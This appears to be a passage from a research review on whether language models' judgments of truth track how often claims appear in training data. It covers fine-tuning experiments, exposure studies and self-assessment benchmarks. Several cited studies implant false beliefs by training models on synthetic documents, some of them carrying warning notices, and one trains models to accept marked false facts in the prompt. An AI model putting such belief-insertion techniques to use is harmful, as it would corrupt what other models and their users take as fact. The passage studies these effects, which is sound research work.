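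During training, performance jumped up and down from one saved copy of the model to another. In a separate arithmetic test, the largest OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. If the swings on misconceptions were similarly fast, the total number of times a myth had appeared in training can't explain them, because it would hardly have changed. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and deeper ways of answering compete inside the model, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses.

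### Repeating a falsehood on purpose

A cleaner test is to train a model on false versions of facts it already knows. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired well-known facts with plausible errors, such as Marseille in place of Paris as the capital of France, and wrote each version in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They trained the models on 52 items and varied the proportion of the text that gave the false version.

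| False versions in the further training | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Although the facts did not change, the models' answers shifted toward the repeated claims. One model that had correctly answered that hockey players hit a puck began to answer "ball", both when asked directly and in a true/false question. The share of unclear answers stayed at about 25–35% in most conditions, so repetition mostly turned right answers into wrong ones rather than unclear ones. The answers tended to change suddenly after long stable periods.

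At 50%, the true and false versions appeared equally often in training, but the model gave the false one in only about three answers in ten, presumably because its original pretraining still had some influence. Given that influence, it is surprising that concrete facts the researchers describe as "high-frequency" shifted more than specialised ones. If each mention simply strengthened a stored association, the most common facts should have been the hardest to change.

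*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied exposure more finely. It trained models on 4,000 sentences that linked institutions to people, changing how often an institution appeared with one person or the other. Each run started from the same copy of the model. The more often the sentences linked an institution to the wrong person, the more the model favoured that person when the institution came up later. This happened in all nine runs, so the direction of the effect seems dependable. Its size doesn't seem dependable, because the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama (0.531 against 0.054).

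Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which students rated how true the same kinds of statement were in three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether those were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for truth. Language models may show a similar pattern for a different reason.

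Much of what people write about a myth is an attempt to correct it, so it matters whether a warning cancels the effect of repetition. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that presented an invented fact as true but opened with a notice that the document was synthetic and false. The models could tell that such documents were untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still shifted what the models accepted. The notices weakened this effect only for outrageous claims. However, an instruction to pretend that the information was true prevented the models from absorbing it.

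A page that asserts a falsehood below a warning notice is different from an article that explains why a myth is wrong. Still, the result means that the number of times a false claim appears may matter even when some of the pages containing it carry a warning.

Repeating a claim is one way to get a model to accept it, but a model can also come to accept a claim that it meets only once. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents about many false facts, each document opening with a marked statement of its fact. The aim was for the model to treat any new fact marked the same way in its prompt as if it had learned it in pretraining. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as training the model on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. Acceptance rose with the number of facts used in training.

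### Asking models how common a claim is

For models whose training text is secret, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, tried asking the models themselves. They started with 211 false statements about the climate and kept those that each model correctly called false, which left 181 for OpenAI's model (the paper calls it both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), 136 for LLaMA 3 and 110 for DeepSeek-v2. They then reworded each statement in six ways that express uncertainty, for instance by adding "may" or "it is believed that".

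The models stopped calling the statement false in about 25% of cases. Wordings about belief had the largest effect, changing the verdict in around half of cases. Those changes are reasonable, because "some people believe the earth is flat" is true.

The researchers also asked each model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make a statement of this type. Models changed their verdicts more often on statements they rated as more common. A rating ten points higher went with about twice the odds of a change for OpenAI's model, 28% higher odds for LLaMA 3 and 61% higher odds for DeepSeek-v2. The link was weak overall, with fit scores of 0.195 for OpenAI's model, 0.027 for LLaMA 3 and 0.037 for DeepSeek-v2, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

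This gives the frequency view only slight support. Nobody checked the estimates against any text, and a model's estimate of how often people say something may have little to do with its training data. The wording alone could also have produced the link. If models rate "it is believed that…" as a common way to speak, the phrase would both raise the frequency estimate and change the verdict. The study also has no true statements for comparison.

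### Counting in open training text

The most direct evidence would come from counting claims in the text a model was trained on, which several developers now release. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts appear in the training data of OLMo, an earlier model in the same series as OLMo3. In every language tested, frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall a fact. This relationship appeared early in pretraining and became clearer later. Like earlier studies of this kind, the paper measured recall rather than judgments of whether claims are true.

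Counting how often names occur together, as *From Data to Knowledge* does, also cannot distinguish a claim from its denial. The sentence "Lima is not the capital of Chile" would add to the count for the false claim that Lima is the capital.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled every event mentioned. About 2% of the labels the annotators were certain of marked the event as false, and these tended to cluster in the same articles. Labels of this type generally record how the article presents an event, so many of that 2% are probably denials, such as "the minister did not resign", rather than false claims. If so, the figure suggests that denials are uncommon, which fits the refutation view's assumption that text rarely records what did not happen.

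He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, did look at verdicts. They searched OLMo's training data, the 11-terabyte Dolma collection, for the names of people and places. They then chose relationships that work in both directions, such as being siblings, spouses or neighbouring countries. "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona" and "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona" are either both true or both false, so a difference in truth can't explain any difference in the verdicts.

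OLMo 2 accepted the claim more readily when the famous name came first, if one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other much less often. There was no significant difference between the two orders when both names were common.

The verdict clearly changes here while the truth does not, but the implications for the frequency view are less clear. The researchers counted names rather than claims, and people probably write the sentence with the famous brother first more often, so claim frequency may differ too. All the test claims were true, so a model that labels anything beginning with a famous name "true" would produce the same result, but would do badly on false claims about Diego Maradona. The scoring was also lenient, because a single "true" among up to 36 versions of the names counted as recognising the fact.

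*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions based on OLMo 2's training text with questions about events after the model's release. The models chose an answer and then judged whether it was right. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, judged its answers correctly 84% and 80% of the time on two sets of questions from the training text, but only 55% and 53% on two sets about later events.

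The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that models can assess themselves on material they have seen but not on new material. The largest model answered 83% and 80% of the familiar questions correctly, so it could have matched its self-assessment score by calling every answer right. The smallest model judged only 28% and 34% of its answers to familiar questions correctly, but 61% and 66% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. A model that called nearly all its answers wrong would score about the same. The two models seem to differ more in how readily they call an answer right than in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also removed any question about later events that one of the models could answer without a list of options, which they acknowledge biases that set towards failures.

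### Comparing a claim with itself

A further approach is to look for a measure of truth that ignores how common a claim is. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, calculated how probable a model finds a claim after a description of factual statements, and how probable it finds the same claim after a description of non-factual ones. The evidence for the claim y is the difference

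E(y) = log q(y | factual) − log q(y | non-factual),

where q is the probability that the model gives to the text. A common phrase should be more probable in both settings, so its commonness should cancel out, along with any effect of unusual words or awkward style.

The researchers tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is chance. In English, the figure was 72.5% using the plain probability of the text and 77.8% using the comparison of the two settings. Averaged over all eight languages, the figures were 64.4% and 68.9%.

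The first of these numbers supports the frequency view. Without being asked about truth, the model assigned higher probability to the true statements than to the false ones most of the time, as we would expect if the true statements were closer to the text it was trained on. The improvement suggests that the model also has some information about truth that probability alone does not capture.

The method does not necessarily separate truth from frequency. The effect of frequency cancels only if commonness raises both probabilities by the same amount, and Srey and colleagues say that whether it does is an empirical question. A myth that people mostly repeat in confident, factual-sounding prose could become more probable in the factual setting than in the other setting, and would then look true. The researchers could test this with an open model by checking whether the difference E still rises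 with the number of times the training text states a claim.
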